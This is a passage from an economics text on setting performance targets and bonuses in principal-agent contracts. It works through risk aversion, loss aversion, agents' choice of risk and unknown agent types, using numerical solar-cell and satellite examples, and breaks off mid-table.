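A principal that can't raise the bonus may still be able to reward the agent's work so far with the chance to continue on good terms, because the agent earns rent from the remaining work. Cetemen and colleagues study a principal that can review a project once while it is under way and then change the terms. In their model, the principal's gain is the output minus what it pays the agent.

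The best policy leads to at most four outcomes. An agent with a poor score loses the job and gets nothing. An agent with a better score continues with a difficult final target, and one with an even better score continues with an easy final target. An agent with an exceptional score may receive the maximum bonus immediately and stop working.

An easier final target raises the agent's expected pay without reducing the principal's output, since the agent still works. Once the score is good enough to justify making the target any easier, the principal should make it as easy as possible while keeping the agent working, so the policy has no intermediate targets. Paying the full bonus immediately rewards the agent even more, but the principal loses the remaining work.

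In one numerical example, the project lasts 1.5 units of time, and effort costs 0.6 and produces 1 per unit of time. The smallest bonus that can motivate the agent without a review is 1.96. With the bonus capped at 2, the principal expects to gain 0.195 without a review and 0.239, or 23% more, with a review at time 1.09. With a cap of 5, a review at any time makes the principal worse off.

Raising the cap would help far more than adding the review. With a bonus of 5 and no review, the principal can raise the final target from about 1.0 to 2.5, which increases its expected gain to about 0.50, compared with a maximum of 0.60 if effort were visible. A review is therefore mainly useful to organisations that can't offer a larger bonus.

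A review can get an agent to work even when no permitted final bonus would. Half of the project on its own would need a bonus of only 1.34, and the rent from the later phase helps to motivate the earlier one. Cetemen and colleagues prove that a review makes full effort possible when the cap on the bonus is slightly below the usual minimum.

The date of the review matters because an early score is weak evidence of effort, while a late one leaves little future work to offer as a reward. When the cap is tight, the best date is not close to the start or the end. In another example, the principal gains about 5.5% more by choosing at random between two dates without telling the agent which. In the model, a very early review is never best, so employers who use short probation periods must have other reasons, such as finding out whether a new employee suits the job.

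## Risk-averse and loss-averse agents

Rare, large bonuses looked cheap in the previous section because the agent cared only about its average pay. A risk-averse agent wants something extra for bearing the uncertainty. Holmström (2016), in *Lecture Slides*, defines the certainty equivalent of an uncertain payment as the sure sum that the agent would value exactly as much. The risk premium is the gap between the average payment and that sure sum. It is roughly

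½·ρ·(variance of pay)

where ρ measures how strongly the agent dislikes risk. The formula is exact if pay follows a bell curve and ρ does not depend on how rich the agent is. For a bonus, which is either paid or not, it is an approximation. If the agent earns a bonus B with probability P, the variance is B²·P·(1 − P), and the exact certainty equivalent for an agent with a constant ρ is

−(1/ρ)·ln(1 − P + P·e^(−ρB))

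The target affects the premium by changing both the agent's chance of earning the bonus and the size of the bonus the principal has to offer.

The previous section's agent either works at a cost of 0.1 or idles, with σ = 1. If ρ = 1, the agent is mildly risk-averse. It would accept a sure 0.139 in place of an even chance of 0.30 or nothing, whereas a risk-neutral agent would ask for 0.15.

| Target T | Bonus, risk-neutral | Expected pay, risk-neutral | Bonus, risk-averse | Expected pay, risk-averse |
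|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.247 | 0.28 | 0.236 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.147 | 0.31 | 0.155 |
| 1.4 | 0.38 | 0.131 | 0.43 | 0.149 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.117 | 1.17 | 0.185 |
| 3 | 4.67 | 0.106 | none | none |

With a risk-neutral agent, the principal gains from every increase in the target. With this agent, the principal should stop raising the target at about 1.4. At a target of 3, no bonus will make the agent work, since it values a 2.3% chance of any sum, however large, at no more than 0.023. In the top row, where the target is easy, a slightly smaller bonus is enough than a risk-neutral agent would need, because the agent expects to earn the bonus and dislikes the prospect of missing it.

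### What the bonus has to do

Risk aversion does not always pull the target down. The direction depends on which constraint determines the size of the bonus.

Suppose first that the principal wants some level of effort below the agent's capacity, and can make up any shortfall in the agent's pay with the fixed payment w. The bonus then has a single job, which is to make the last bit of effort worth its cost. Let m be the cost to the agent of raising expected quality by one more unit. The agent stops at the intended effort if B·φ(z_A)/σ = m, so B = mσ/φ(z_A), and the variance of pay is

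(mσ)²·Φ(z_A)·(1 − Φ(z_A))/φ(z_A)²

In units of (mσ)², the variance is 1.57 at a margin of zero, 2.28 at one standard deviation and 7.6 at two, with the same values for negative margins. Risk is therefore lowest when the target equals expected quality. The outcome is most uncertain there, but the bonus can also be at its smallest, because extra effort raises the chance of success the most. The smaller bonus lowers the variance by more than the uncertainty raises it. A principal whose target is two standard deviations below expected quality could cut the variance by four-fifths by raising the target to expected quality. In this case risk aversion is a reason to set a harder target, and if expected quality is above the requirement, the best target is also above it.

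Now take an agent at its capacity limit. It makes full effort under a wide range of targets, so the bonus only has to cover the cost of that effort. This means B·Φ(z_A) = c, and the variance is

c²·(1 − Φ(z_A))/Φ(z_A)

which falls steadily as the target gets easier. In the earlier example with a = 1.2, c = 0.05 and σ = 0.2, the standard deviation of pay is 0.115 at a target of 1.40, 0.050 at 1.20, 0.022 at 1.00 and 0.015 at 0.92. This is why a risk-averse agent is cheapest to hire at the bottom of the range, below the requirement.

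In the solar-cell example, with effort to spare and no fixed payment, the bonus must both cover the cost of the work and make the agent stop at the right effort. Suppose ρ = 0.1, so that the agent values an even chance of 13 at 4.5 instead of 6.5. To accept a bonus not much larger than its costs, the agent needs a margin of 2.16 standard deviations, compared with 1.82 for a risk-neutral agent. The principal still wants the same expected quality of 1.27, so the target drops from 1.09 to 1.06, which is still above the requirement. The principal's expected payment rises by only about 0.2.

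Hu and colleagues study the first of these situations, where a manager's bonus has to supply an incentive at the margin. They set a risk-neutral manager's target exactly at the effort the firm wants. If the manager is sufficiently risk-averse, they find that the firm should set the target below that effort, as insurance in addition to the usual cut in the bonus.

The variance formula alone would leave the target at expected quality, so the reason to set it lower must be something the formula misses. It is probably the effect in the top row of the table, that an agent that usually earns the bonus minds missing it more and so works harder for the same money. For an agent with exponential utility (a constant ρ) that values an even chance of its bonus at 44% of the bonus, the cheapest target is about 0.4 standard deviations below expected quality, where the agent succeeds 65% of the time. The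 saving is small, about 5% of the risk premium.

The same effect matters much more when choosing between an easy target and a hard one. For a risk-neutral manager, targets one standard deviation below and above expected quality require the same bonus. For the agent just described, the hard target requires twice the bonus and two and a half times the risk premium of the easy one. This could well explain the preference for low targets in the American Accounting Association's summary.

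### The satellite model with a risk-averse agent

*Towards a Theory of Systems Engineering Processes*, the second of the 2019 satellite papers, models a risk-neutral principal and one risk-averse agent. The agent's risk aversion is ρ = 2 when money is measured as a share of the project's value, so the agent would accept a certain 0.28 in place of an even chance of the project's full value. Effort costs c·e², and as before the project is worth 1 if quality reaches 1 and nothing otherwise. Safarkhani and colleagues solve eight cases, which combine an easy (a = 2.5) or hard (a = 1.5) task, a low (c = 0.1) or high (c = 0.4) effort cost, and noise of 0.1 or 0.4.

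Safarkhani and colleagues report that every target is above 1. Targets rise with uncertainty, and they fall when the agent's effort costs more or the task is harder. The bonus rises in all three cases. They reason that under more uncertainty the principal asks for more to hedge against failure and pays more to keep the agent interested, while for a costly or difficult job the principal must offer an easier contract to attract the agent.

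In the paper's results and conclusion, targets fall as tasks become more complex, as in the earlier calculation for a quadratic cost. The mismatch noted there comes only from the abstract, which wrongly states that targets rise.

The next table gives the principal's published payoffs and, beside them, targets calculated with the method used for the solar cells. The targets are given once for the paper's risk-averse agent and once for a risk-neutral agent, with everything else unchanged.

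| Task and agent | Noise σ | Target, risk-averse | Target, risk-neutral | Published payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, low cost | 0.1 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Easy, low cost | 0.4 | 1.64 | 1.66 | 0.93 |
| Hard, low cost | 0.1 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| Hard, low cost | 0.4 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 0.79 |
| Easy, high cost | 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| Easy, high cost | 0.4 | 1.39 | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| Hard, high cost | 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.72 |
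| Hard, high cost | 0.4 | 1.11 | 1.29 | 0.45 |

(In the hard, low-cost case with high noise, the agent is at full effort, and 1.32 is the lowest of several targets that suit a risk-neutral agent equally well.)

Unlike the contracts in the first paper, these match the calculation, except for one bonus. Safarkhani and colleagues print two of them, both for the hard task and the expensive agent, in a part of the paper about agents of unknown type. With low noise, the target is 1.06 and the bonus is 0.29. An agent offered this contract works at 81% of capacity, reaches the target 94% of the time and makes a very small net gain. The principal's payoff is 0.71, close to the published 0.72. With high noise, the printed target of 1.11 also matches the calculation, but the printed bonus of 0.08 must be a misprint, because the agent would do almost no work for it. A bonus of about 0.53 gives the principal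 roughly 0.44, near the published figure.

Comparing the two papers does not show whether risk aversion raises targets, because they differ in several other ways. The first has risk-neutral agents and targets below 1 on hard tasks, and the second has a risk-averse agent and targets above 1 everywhere. But the second also has one agent instead of two, a quadratic cost of effort instead of a linear one, costs up to eight times higher and twice as much noise at the top of the range. Safarkhani and colleagues also replaced the search routine that had probably caused the first paper's low targets.

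With everything else held fixed, risk aversion lowers the target or leaves it about the same in all eight cases. The drop is largest, from 1.29 to 1.11, when the work is expensive and the outcome is most uncertain, because the agent then has the most money at stake. Risk aversion never lowers the target below the requirement in these cases, but it might if the agent were more risk-averse or the task noisier.

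In a variant, the project gains 0.2 for each unit of quality beyond the requirement, and the principal may also pay for quality beyond the target. Safarkhani and colleagues find that the bonus for reaching the target then shrinks, and that the principal pays for quality beyond the target at almost the same rate as the project gains from it. Payoffs range from 1.2 for the easy, low-cost task down to 0.56 for the hard, high-cost task with high noise. They are higher than before in all eight cases, partly because the project is now worth more.

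### Is a single bonus the right form of pay?

When noise follows a bell curve, a bonus for hitting a target is usually a worse way to pay a risk-averse agent than a straight commission. A commission of m for each unit of quality gives the same marginal incentive as the bonuses considered above, and the variance of the agent's pay is (mσ)². The best-placed bonus has a variance 57% higher.

Holmström derived the general condition for the best pay schedule in 1979. For a risk-neutral principal it reads

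1/u′(s(q)) = λ + μ·f_e(q)/f(q)

Here s(q) is the agent's pay for a result q, and u′ is how much the agent values one more unit of money at that level of pay. The density f(q) is how likely the result is at the intended effort, and f_e(q) is the rate at which that likelihood changes as the agent works harder. The number λ is set high enough for the agent to accept the task, and μ, which is positive, reflects how much incentive the agent needs.

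An extra dollar means less to the agent the more it has, so the left-hand side rises with pay. If the principal could observe effort, μ would be zero, pay would be flat, and the agent would bear no risk. When effort is hidden, the principal pays more than this flat wage for results that suggest hard work and less for results that suggest slacking. Holmström treats the size of f_e/f as a ratio of benefit to cost, because the principal gets more incentive for each unit of risk it imposes when f_e/f is further from zero.

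His example is a repairman whose effort e determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks. The repairman's utility is twice the square root of his pay, his effort costs him e², and the time until a breakdown follows an exponential distribution. For one choice of λ, the best schedule pays (1/4 + q/2)² for a machine that lasts for time q. He receives 1/16 if the machine breaks immediately, 1/4 if it lasts the average time of one half, and 9/16 if it lasts twice the average. If his effort were visible, then with the same λ he would receive a flat 1/4 and keep the machine running twice as long on average.

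The requirement r does not appear in the condition. The lecture slides state more generally that, to a risk-neutral principal, it matters only that the result is a signal of effort, and that the solution would be the same if the principal's profit were some other function of the result. The task's requirement determines how much effort the principal wants. For a given level of effort, the shape of pay depends on what each result reveals about effort and on the agent's attitude to risk.

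Holmström also objects to single bonuses because real agents can see how they are doing as they work. A salesperson with a monthly quota works hard near the end of the month if the quota is close, and eases off once it is met or out of reach. A commission rewards every sale equally. Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1987 that a commission is best for an agent that works in many small steps with bell-curve noise and constant risk aversion ρ. If quality equals effort plus noise with variance σ², and each unit of quality is worth 1 to the principal, the best commission rate is 1/(1 + ρσ²k), where k is how fast the marginal cost of effort rises. When ρ, σ² and k all equal 1, the agent keeps half of what it produces, and this share shrinks as noise or risk aversion grows.

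### Very low targets with severe penalties

With bell-curve noise, f_e/f is proportional to the result minus its expected value, so a bad enough result makes the right-hand side of Holmström's condition negative. Since the left-hand side can't be negative, no schedule satisfies the condition at every result.

Extremely bad results are extremely strong evidence that the agent slacked. Mirrlees showed that the principal can use this to come as close as it likes to what it could achieve if it could observe effort. It pays a flat wage, sets a target so low that a diligent agent almost never misses it, and imposes a terrible penalty for missing it.

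In the solar-cell example, expected quality is 1.27, and the agent's cost of effort rises by 1 for each standard deviation added to expected quality. The penalty must equal 1/φ(z_A) to keep the agent at the effort that produces this expected quality. The penalty and the expected loss below are in the same units as the cost of effort, which is 12.7 for the whole job.

| Target T | Margin z_A | Chance of a miss | Penalty | Expected loss |
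|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 18.5 | 0.42 |
| 0.97 | 3 | 1 in 741 | 226 | 0.30 |
| 0.87 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 7,470 | 0.24 |
| 0.77 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 673,000 | 0.19 |

The principal has to compensate the agent for the expected loss, which shrinks towards zero as the target falls. When the margin is three standard deviations or more, the target is below the requirement, even though the agent has plenty of effort to spare and the project succeeds 99.7% of the time.

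This is the opposite of the very high targets that Quintero Jaramillo found cheapest for risk-neutral agents that cannot owe money. Both schemes rely on the far tail of the outcome distribution, where the evidence about effort is strongest. The principal uses the bottom tail if it can punish and the top tail if it can only reward.

Few principals can punish on this scale. Zhou and Swan (*Performance Thresholds in Managerial Incentive Contracts*, 2003) note that extreme penalties beat the best commission only if there is no limit to how badly off the agent can become. According to lecture notes from the Kellogg School of Management, a closely related contract is not credible when the agent has no money to pay. Also, nobody can check a claim about what happens once in 3.5 million projects. If the lower tail is even slightly fatter than the bell curve's, the principal will ruin diligent agents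 far more often than planned.

Zhou and Swan exclude such penalties from their own model by assumption. A risk-averse manager receives a salary, plus a payment that rises with output once output passes a threshold. They prove that some finite threshold always beats a plain commission, because it spares the manager the consequences of very bad luck. Imposing those consequences is expensive because a pay cut hurts more when pay is already low, and the manager wants to be compensated in advance for that risk. Pay also jumps at the threshold, as it does with a bonus.

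Their results on noise are directly relevant to how far to move a target. When noise is very small, the threshold approaches the effort that would be best if the firm could see everything. As noise becomes very large, the threshold falls without limit, but the commission above it also shrinks to zero, leaving the manager with a nearly flat salary. The threshold is low then because results carry too little information to be worth rewarding, so the firm has mostly stopped using pay to motivate the manager. The proofs cover only small changes in effort, so, like the first satellite paper's calculation, they could miss cases where the agent would rather do nothing.

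### When extreme results are mostly luck

Real performance figures often have fatter tails than the bell curve. Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Salas-Fumás (2008), in *Performance standards and optimal incentives*, work out the best pay for "semi-heavy" tails, using the variance-gamma family of distributions. With such tails, very good and very bad results come mainly from luck and are weak evidence of effort, so there is no point in exposing the agent to them. The best pay rises around an expected standard and is nearly flat at the bottom and top, much like the common salary plus capped bonus.

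*Una manera eficient per pagar als directius d'empreses* (2008), Gutiérrez's summary for the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, adds that this general shape does not depend on the agent's particular attitude to risk. In the worked example, replacing the curve with three straight lines, as firms do in practice, costs less than 1%.

With the Laplace distribution, the sharp-peaked one from the previous section, f_e/f has only two values, one for every result above expected quality and another for every result below. Holmström's condition then gives two levels of pay, so a risk-averse agent should receive a single bonus with the target at expected quality. The agent's pay then has half the variance it would have under a commission with the same incentive. With bell-curve noise, the bonus was riskier than the commission. A principal therefore needs to know something about the tails of the distribution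 to choose even the form of pay.

Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Salas-Fumás also predict that as results become more volatile, pay should climb more gently around the standard and the maximum bonus should be larger. They predict a steeper climb and a smaller maximum as the tails get fatter relative to the spread. Frequent measurement also favours a steeper climb. Gutiérrez admits it is puzzling that top executives mostly receive shares and options, which have no cap, when the model fits share prices well.

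### Loss aversion

Risk aversion alone does not easily explain why single bonuses are so common, since under bell-curve noise it favours pay that rises gradually. In *Binary Payment Schemes*, Herweg, Müller and Weinschenk (2010) explain them with loss aversion instead. Their agent compares its pay with what it might have received, and a disappointment hurts it more than a pleasant surprise of the same size pleases it. They find that the best contract then has only two levels of pay, even when the principal has a detailed measure of performance, and that it can be a fixed bonus for passing a threshold.

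To see why, let κ be the amount by which a loss of one unit hurts more than a gain of one unit pleases. An agent with a chance P of a bonus B feels a gain when it wins, in proportion to the chance it had of losing, and a loss when it misses, in proportion to the chance it had of winning. On average this reduces the value of the contract by

κ·B·P·(1 − P)

A risk premium grows with the square of the bonus, so splitting one large bonus into many small ones, each with its own target, reduces the total premium. Gradual pay therefore suits a risk-averse agent. The cost of loss aversion grows in proportion to the bonus, so splitting the bonus does not reduce that cost.

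Any pay schedule that rises with quality is equivalent to a set of small bonuses, each paid if quality reaches a particular target. If the agent is loss-averse but otherwise risk-neutral, the schedule's total incentive and total disappointment are the sums of those from each bonus. The principal therefore does best to put all the money into one bonus, at the target that gives the most incentive relative to the disappointment it causes.

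An easy target suits this agent. Let κ = 0.5, and let the cost of raising expected quality by one standard deviation again be 1. Under a commission, the agent's expected loss from disappointment is 0.28. Under a bonus, it is 0.42 with the target one standard deviation above expected quality, 0.31 with the target at expected quality, 0.21 with the target one standard deviation below, and 0.14 with the target two below. An agent that expects to succeed has more to lose by slacking, so the fear of disappointment gives it a reason to work. When the target is hard, that fear weakens the incentive, because the agent can protect itself by working less and expecting nothing.

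The easy target, two standard deviations below expected quality, requires a bonus of 12.5, compared with 2.5 for a target at expected quality, so a cap on pay would bring the target back up. The calculation also assumes that the agent's expectations adjust to the effort it has chosen, and that it would not do better by giving up altogether.

The result depends on the agent's reference point, the level that divides gains from losses. Herweg and colleagues' agent compares its pay with its own expectations. In *Performance targets, effort and risk-taking*, Rablen (2010) instead makes the target itself the reference point and finds that the best target is above expected output. One possible reason is that an agent just short of its reference point feels every bit of the shortfall strongly and works to close the gap. Loss aversion can therefore favour a low target or a high one, and a principal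 would have to know whether its agents judge themselves against their expectations or against the target.

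## Agents who can choose how much risk to take

The agent can often influence the noise σ, which every calculation so far has treated as fixed by the task. The solar-cell contractor can refine a silicon process it already knows, or try a new material that might do much better or fail completely. The principal sees the finished cell but may be unable to judge the method used to make it.

Suppose the agent has already chosen its effort. Its chance of reaching the target is still Φ((a·e − T)/σ). If expected quality a·e is above the target, the fraction is positive, and a larger σ makes success less likely by moving the fraction closer to zero. If expected quality is below the target, the fraction is negative, so the same move toward zero makes success more likely. An agent that expects to beat the target therefore prefers safer methods, while one that expects to miss it prefers riskier ones.

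Suppose both of the contractor's methods have an expected quality of 1.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the known process and 0.4 for the new material. If the target is 1.0, the contractor has a 98% chance of earning the bonus with the known process and 60% with the new material, so they choose the safer known process. Raising the target to 1.2 cuts those chances to 2% and 40%, so they switch to the riskier new material.

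If the requirement is 1, raising the target from 1.0 to 1.2 cuts the project's chance of success from 98% to 60%, even though the contractor works just as hard. The whole drop occurs when the target passes the expected quality of 1.1.

A moderate target can also make a project more likely to succeed. Suppose the new material has a slightly higher average of 1.15, and the principal pays a commission on quality. A risk-neutral contractor then chooses the new material, and the project succeeds 65% of the time. A bonus for reaching 1.0 leads the contractor to choose the known process instead, which raises the project's chance of success to 98%.

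On a hard task, the principal may prefer the riskier method. If both methods average only 0.9, the known process meets the requirement 2% of the time and the new material meets it 40% of the time. A target of 0.85 would make the contractor choose the known process, which reaches that target 84% of the time but almost never produces a usable cell.

When the methods have the same average, the agent chooses the one the principal wants if the target and the requirement are on the same side of expected quality. For the agent working at its limit with an expected quality of 1.2, targets from 0.92 to 1.40 are all equally good for the principal. If that agent can choose its σ, the principal should therefore avoid the targets above 1.2.

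The high targets that reduced rent also become less attractive. In that example, expected quality was 1, σ was 1, and a bonus of 0.74 at a target of 2 cost the principal 0.117 on average. An agent that doubles σ raises its chance of the bonus from 16% to 31% and the principal's expected payment from 0.117 to 0.227.

### An experiment with thresholds and gambles

The grid-counting experiment by Campos-Mercade and colleagues shows how thresholds affect risk-taking as well as effort. In each of 20 rounds, participants recruited online in the UK chose how many grids to solve, from 0 to 100. A computer then picked one round, and participants had to solve the number they had chosen for that round. Each grid took about 25 seconds and paid £0.10.

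In most rounds, participants could swap the safe rate of £0.10 per grid for a gamble that paid £0.20 per grid half the time and £0, £0.025 or £0.05 otherwise. Most rounds also offered an extra £3 if participants' earnings from the grids reached a threshold of £2, £4, £8 or £10, which took 20, 40, 80 or 100 grids at the safe rate.

The gamble halves the work needed for a chance at the £3. At the £8 threshold, a participant who plays safe solves 80 grids and earns £11 for certain. One who takes the gamble that can pay nothing needs to solve only 40 grids for a 50% chance of earning £11. Average pay per grid is the same, so someone who finds each additional grid more tiresome than the last may well prefer to gamble.

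For participants who want to pass whatever happens, the gamble has the opposite effect. If the bad rate is £0.05, they would need 40 grids to be sure of reaching £2, compared with 20 at the safe rate. More risk means more work, so they have a reason to avoid it even if they don't mind risk itself.

The main test used the 201 of 1,092 participants who had chosen between 40 and 80 grids when there was neither a threshold nor a gamble. For them, thresholds of 20 and 40 grids were easy, and thresholds of 80 and 100 were hard. Compared with rounds that offered the gamble without a threshold, hard thresholds raised effort by 3.6 grids and the share who gambled by 8.6 percentage points. Easy thresholds lowered effort by 5.0 grids and left gambling unchanged. Campos-Mercade and colleagues attribute the lower effort to an income effect, since people who are sure of the £3 have less need to earn more.

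The effects depended on how much people would have worked anyway. Among those who had chosen fewer than 20 grids at the start, even the threshold of 20 raised effort strongly, and 40 raised it more, but 80 and 100 raised it no further. Among those who had chosen more than 60, the thresholds of 20 and 40 reduced effort. Gambling increased most among people whose usual effort was somewhat below the threshold. This fits the formula, because these people had a bonus within reach but expected to miss it.

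The evidence that hard thresholds encourage gambling is stronger than the evidence that easy ones discourage it. Participants who arranged to pass in every case gambled less than they had without a threshold, but their own choices put them in that group. Also, nobody could gamble at the two hard thresholds and still be sure of passing, because 100 grids at the bad rate would earn at most £5.

The experiment also suggests that a principal can benefit from controlling the agent's method. When participants could not gamble, they put in more effort at the thresholds of 80 and 100 than in any round in which they could gamble.

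### A bonus for money managers

Fund managers choose how much risk to take as part of their job. In *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, Palomino and Prat (2002) study how an investor should pay a manager when the investor cannot see the manager's research or the portfolio's riskiness. In their model, the investor and the manager are both risk-neutral, and the manager's pay cannot fall below zero. One level of risk gives the highest expected return, and safer or riskier portfolios earn less on average.

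Some common forms of pay distort how much risk the manager takes. If pay rises faster at high returns, as it does with stock options, the manager gains more from good luck than they lose from bad luck, and so takes too much risk. If pay rises more slowly at high returns, the manager takes too little risk. A single bonus can avoid both problems.

In the simplest case, luck is symmetric and a manager who does no research can only hold a riskless asset with a modest return. The best threshold is the expected return of the best portfolio. That portfolio has an even chance of reaching the threshold, and every other portfolio has a lower expected return and therefore a smaller chance, so the manager chooses the best one. A bonus of twice the cost of research just covers that cost on average and leaves the manager no rent.

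Palomino and Prat illustrate the choice with three portfolios. The safest is equally likely to return any amount from 4 to 6, the middle one any amount from 3.2 to 7.2, and the riskiest any amount from 0 to 10. The investor wants the middle one because its average return is 5.2, compared with 5 for the other two.

| Threshold | Safest portfolio | Middle portfolio | Riskiest portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
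| 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 5.2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 6.0 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The entries are the chances of earning the bonus. The manager picks the middle portfolio at any threshold between 4.8 and 5.33. (The paper gives a wider range, 4.5 to 5.83, which would be right if the middle portfolio averaged 5.5.)

A manager who does no research can still buy risky assets at random and may earn the bonus by luck, so the investor has to leave the manager some rent. Palomino and Prat show that a single bonus is still among the best contracts, provided that the usual calculus conditions identify the manager's best choice. When setting the threshold for the bonus, the investor now has to balance getting the manager to take the efficient risk against keeping the rent low.

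Reducing the rent can require either a higher or a lower threshold. With risk held fixed, a higher threshold lowers the rent, as before. But when managers choose their own risk, a lower threshold leads both idle and diligent managers to choose safer portfolios, which makes returns less noisy and therefore better evidence of research.

Which effect is larger depends on how much expected return the manager loses by changing the risk. Suppose returns follow a bell curve, expected return is highest when the standard deviation σ is 1, and any other σ reduces it by ½·γ·(σ − 1)². When research costs little and adds little to returns, the investor should set the threshold above the best portfolio's expected return if γ is greater than about 1.25, and below it if γ is smaller. At γ = 1.25, halving the risk from σ = 1 lowers expected return by about 0.16.

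Surprisingly, this predicts that managers who can easily change their risk, such as those free to trade any stock, should get easy thresholds and will be too cautious. It also predicts that managers with fewer options, such as those choosing among real projects, should get harder thresholds and will take too much risk. A solar-cell contractor probably belongs with the second group, because switching to an untested material is expensive.

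### When gambling is free

Palomino and Prat's manager can't gamble without giving up some expected return. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) drops that restriction. Its agent sees a provisional result and can then add any noise it likes, as long as the average stays the same.

Suppose the target is 1, the provisional quality is 0.9, and the worst possible quality is 0. The agent can take a bet that gives a quality of 1 with probability 90% and 0 otherwise, so a result just short of the target is now worth 90% of the bonus. More generally, if the bonus is B and the target is T, an agent who can gamble freely values each unit of provisional quality up to the target at B/T, as if the single bonus were a commission that stops at the target.

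In the first solar-cell example, with effort to spare, the best contract has a target of 1.09 and a bonus of 13.2. If the contractor can gamble freely, it no longer needs a margin of safety, so it lowers its expected quality from 1.27 to 1.00. The project's chance of success then falls from 99.7% to about 90%, and the principal's expected gain falls from 87.0 to 78.6.

The best single-bonus contract now sets the target exactly at the requirement and, with a bonus of 14, gives the principal 79.6. The contractor's successful bets land exactly on the target, so a target below the requirement would produce useless cells, while one above it would make the contractor gamble with cells that were already good enough.

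Barron and colleagues find that a plain commission is best when the principal values each increase in quality equally and the agent is risk-neutral with limited liability. Under a commission, the agent has nothing to gain from gambling. If the agent loses something by gambling, pay can rise faster at high results, up to the point where the agent would start to gamble. The less the agent loses by gambling, the closer the best contract is to a commission. So a large bonus for a single target makes sense mainly where the agent has few ways to gamble or loses something by doing so.

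Their result also shows that the worst possible outcome matters, because the commission has to start from that outcome to deter bets. If the agent can risk a disaster, most of its pay is just for avoiding one, and motivating effort becomes very expensive.

### Gambling partway through

An agent that can see how it is doing may change its methods partway through. Palomino and Prat cite studies of fund managers who took more risk after a poor first part of the year and less after a good one. They suspect that a single bonus is less suitable when a manager can adjust the portfolio every day.

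But a principal may want an agent that is far behind to take more risk. *Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026) studies a long project that succeeds when visible progress reaches a target. The agent secretly chooses between a safe method and a risky one, which is faster but more likely to cause a breakdown that ends the project in failure. The best contract allows the risky method while the target is far away, with no penalty for breakdowns. Near the target there is more to lose, so the contract penalises breakdowns and also pays less for progress, because a high reward for speed would tempt the agent to take risks. Under additional assumptions, the contract switches only once, and the agent's effort drops at that point before rising again towards the finish.

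### A target for each option

If the agent only has to choose among options, and effort is not a concern, the principal can in theory make it choose perfectly. Abbas and Matheson do this in *Utility-Probability Duality* by giving each option its own target, which they call the aspiration equivalent.

Start by scaling the principal's utility so that the worst result counts as 0 and the best as 1. The expected utility of each option is then a number between 0 and 1. The option's aspiration equivalent is the quality it has exactly that probability of exceeding:

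P(q > target) = expected utility

An agent that wants the best chance of success compares the probabilities on the left. These equal the expected utilities on the right, so it picks the option the principal likes best.

For the satellite builder, utility jumps from 0 to 1 at the requirement, r. Expected utility is then the chance of meeting the requirement, so every option has the same aspiration equivalent, r. If the value is all-or-nothing and the agent's only task is to choose a method, the target should equal the requirement. The only reasons to set it higher or lower are to motivate effort or to limit pay.

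The targets differ when a near miss still has value. Suppose again that utility rises in proportion to quality until quality reaches 1, then stays at 1. The contractor has two options.

| Option | Average quality | σ | Expected utility | Own target | Chance of own target | Chance of reaching 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known process | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| New material | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.43 |

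The principal prefers the known process because the new material's best results add nothing, while its worst results are harmful. The contractor would choose the new material if both options had a target of 1, but it chooses the known process when each option has its own target.

To calculate these targets, the principal has to know its own utility function and the full distribution of results for each option. A principal that knew that much could tell the contractor to use the known process. The method is more useful when the agent discovers options later and works out their targets from the principal's formula. Abbas and Matheson assume that the two sides agree on the probabilities or that the principal trusts the agent's estimates. But an agent that earns a bonus has a reason to give low estimates. If the contractor says that the known process averages 0.80, its target drops to 0.76, which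 it will almost certainly reach.

### One target for unknown options

The principal often has to set one target before anyone knows the options. In *Optimizing Fixed Targets in Organizations Through Simulation*, Hupman and Abbas (2014) looked for the target that leads to the smallest loss of value when a manager picks the option most likely to reach it.

Their explanation starts from the manager's willingness to accept risk. Consider an option with average result μ and variance σ². To accept a little more variance, the manager needs the average to rise by (μ − T)/(2σ²) for each unit of variance. A principal with constant risk aversion ρ needs it to rise by ρ/2. The two agree when

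T = μ − ρσ²

A risk-neutral principal should set the target at the expected result, as the investor does in the simplest case of Palomino and Prat's model. A risk-averse principal should set it lower, so that the manager expects to meet it and has a reason to avoid risks that could make them miss it.

In the simulations, each option's average and variance were random numbers between 0 and 1. With two options and a risk-neutral organisation, the best target was 0.5, the middle of the range of averages. The best target fell as the organisation became more risk-averse, eventually reaching zero.

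The best target rose with the number of options, because a manager with more options is more likely to have one with a high average and a low variance. A target that is too low lets the manager settle for a safe but mediocre option. With a target of zero, the average loss was about 0.05 when the manager had two options and more than 0.25 when it had twenty.

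## One target when ability or difficulty is unknown

So far the principal has known the agent's costs and the difficulty of the task, and only luck was uncertain. But a satellite builder often can't tell whether a contractor will find the work cheap or expensive, while the contractor has a fair idea. Economists call what the agent privately knows about itself and the task its type. They call the problem caused by hidden types adverse selection.

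Not knowing the agent's type is different from extra noise (a larger σ), because the agent knows its type when it decides whether to work but can't foresee luck any better than the principal can. When the agent has effort to spare, a larger σ calls for a higher target. Doubt about the type can call for a lower one, because a target that suits an able agent may make a less able one give up.

### Low-cost and high-cost contractors

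Suppose the first solar-cell example (V = 100, a = 2, σ = 0.1 and r = 1) has two kinds of contractor. Full effort costs a low-cost contractor 20 and a high-cost one 40. Both are risk-neutral, and pay cannot fall below zero. A principal that could tell them apart would offer the low-cost contractor a bonus of 13.2 for reaching 1.09, and the high-cost contractor a bonus of 25.8 for reaching 1.06. The table shows what happens if both kinds get the same offer.

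| Target T | Bonus B | Low-cost contractor's net | Principal's gain from it | High-cost contractor's net | Principal's gain from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | 13.2 | 0 | 87.0 | idle | 0 |
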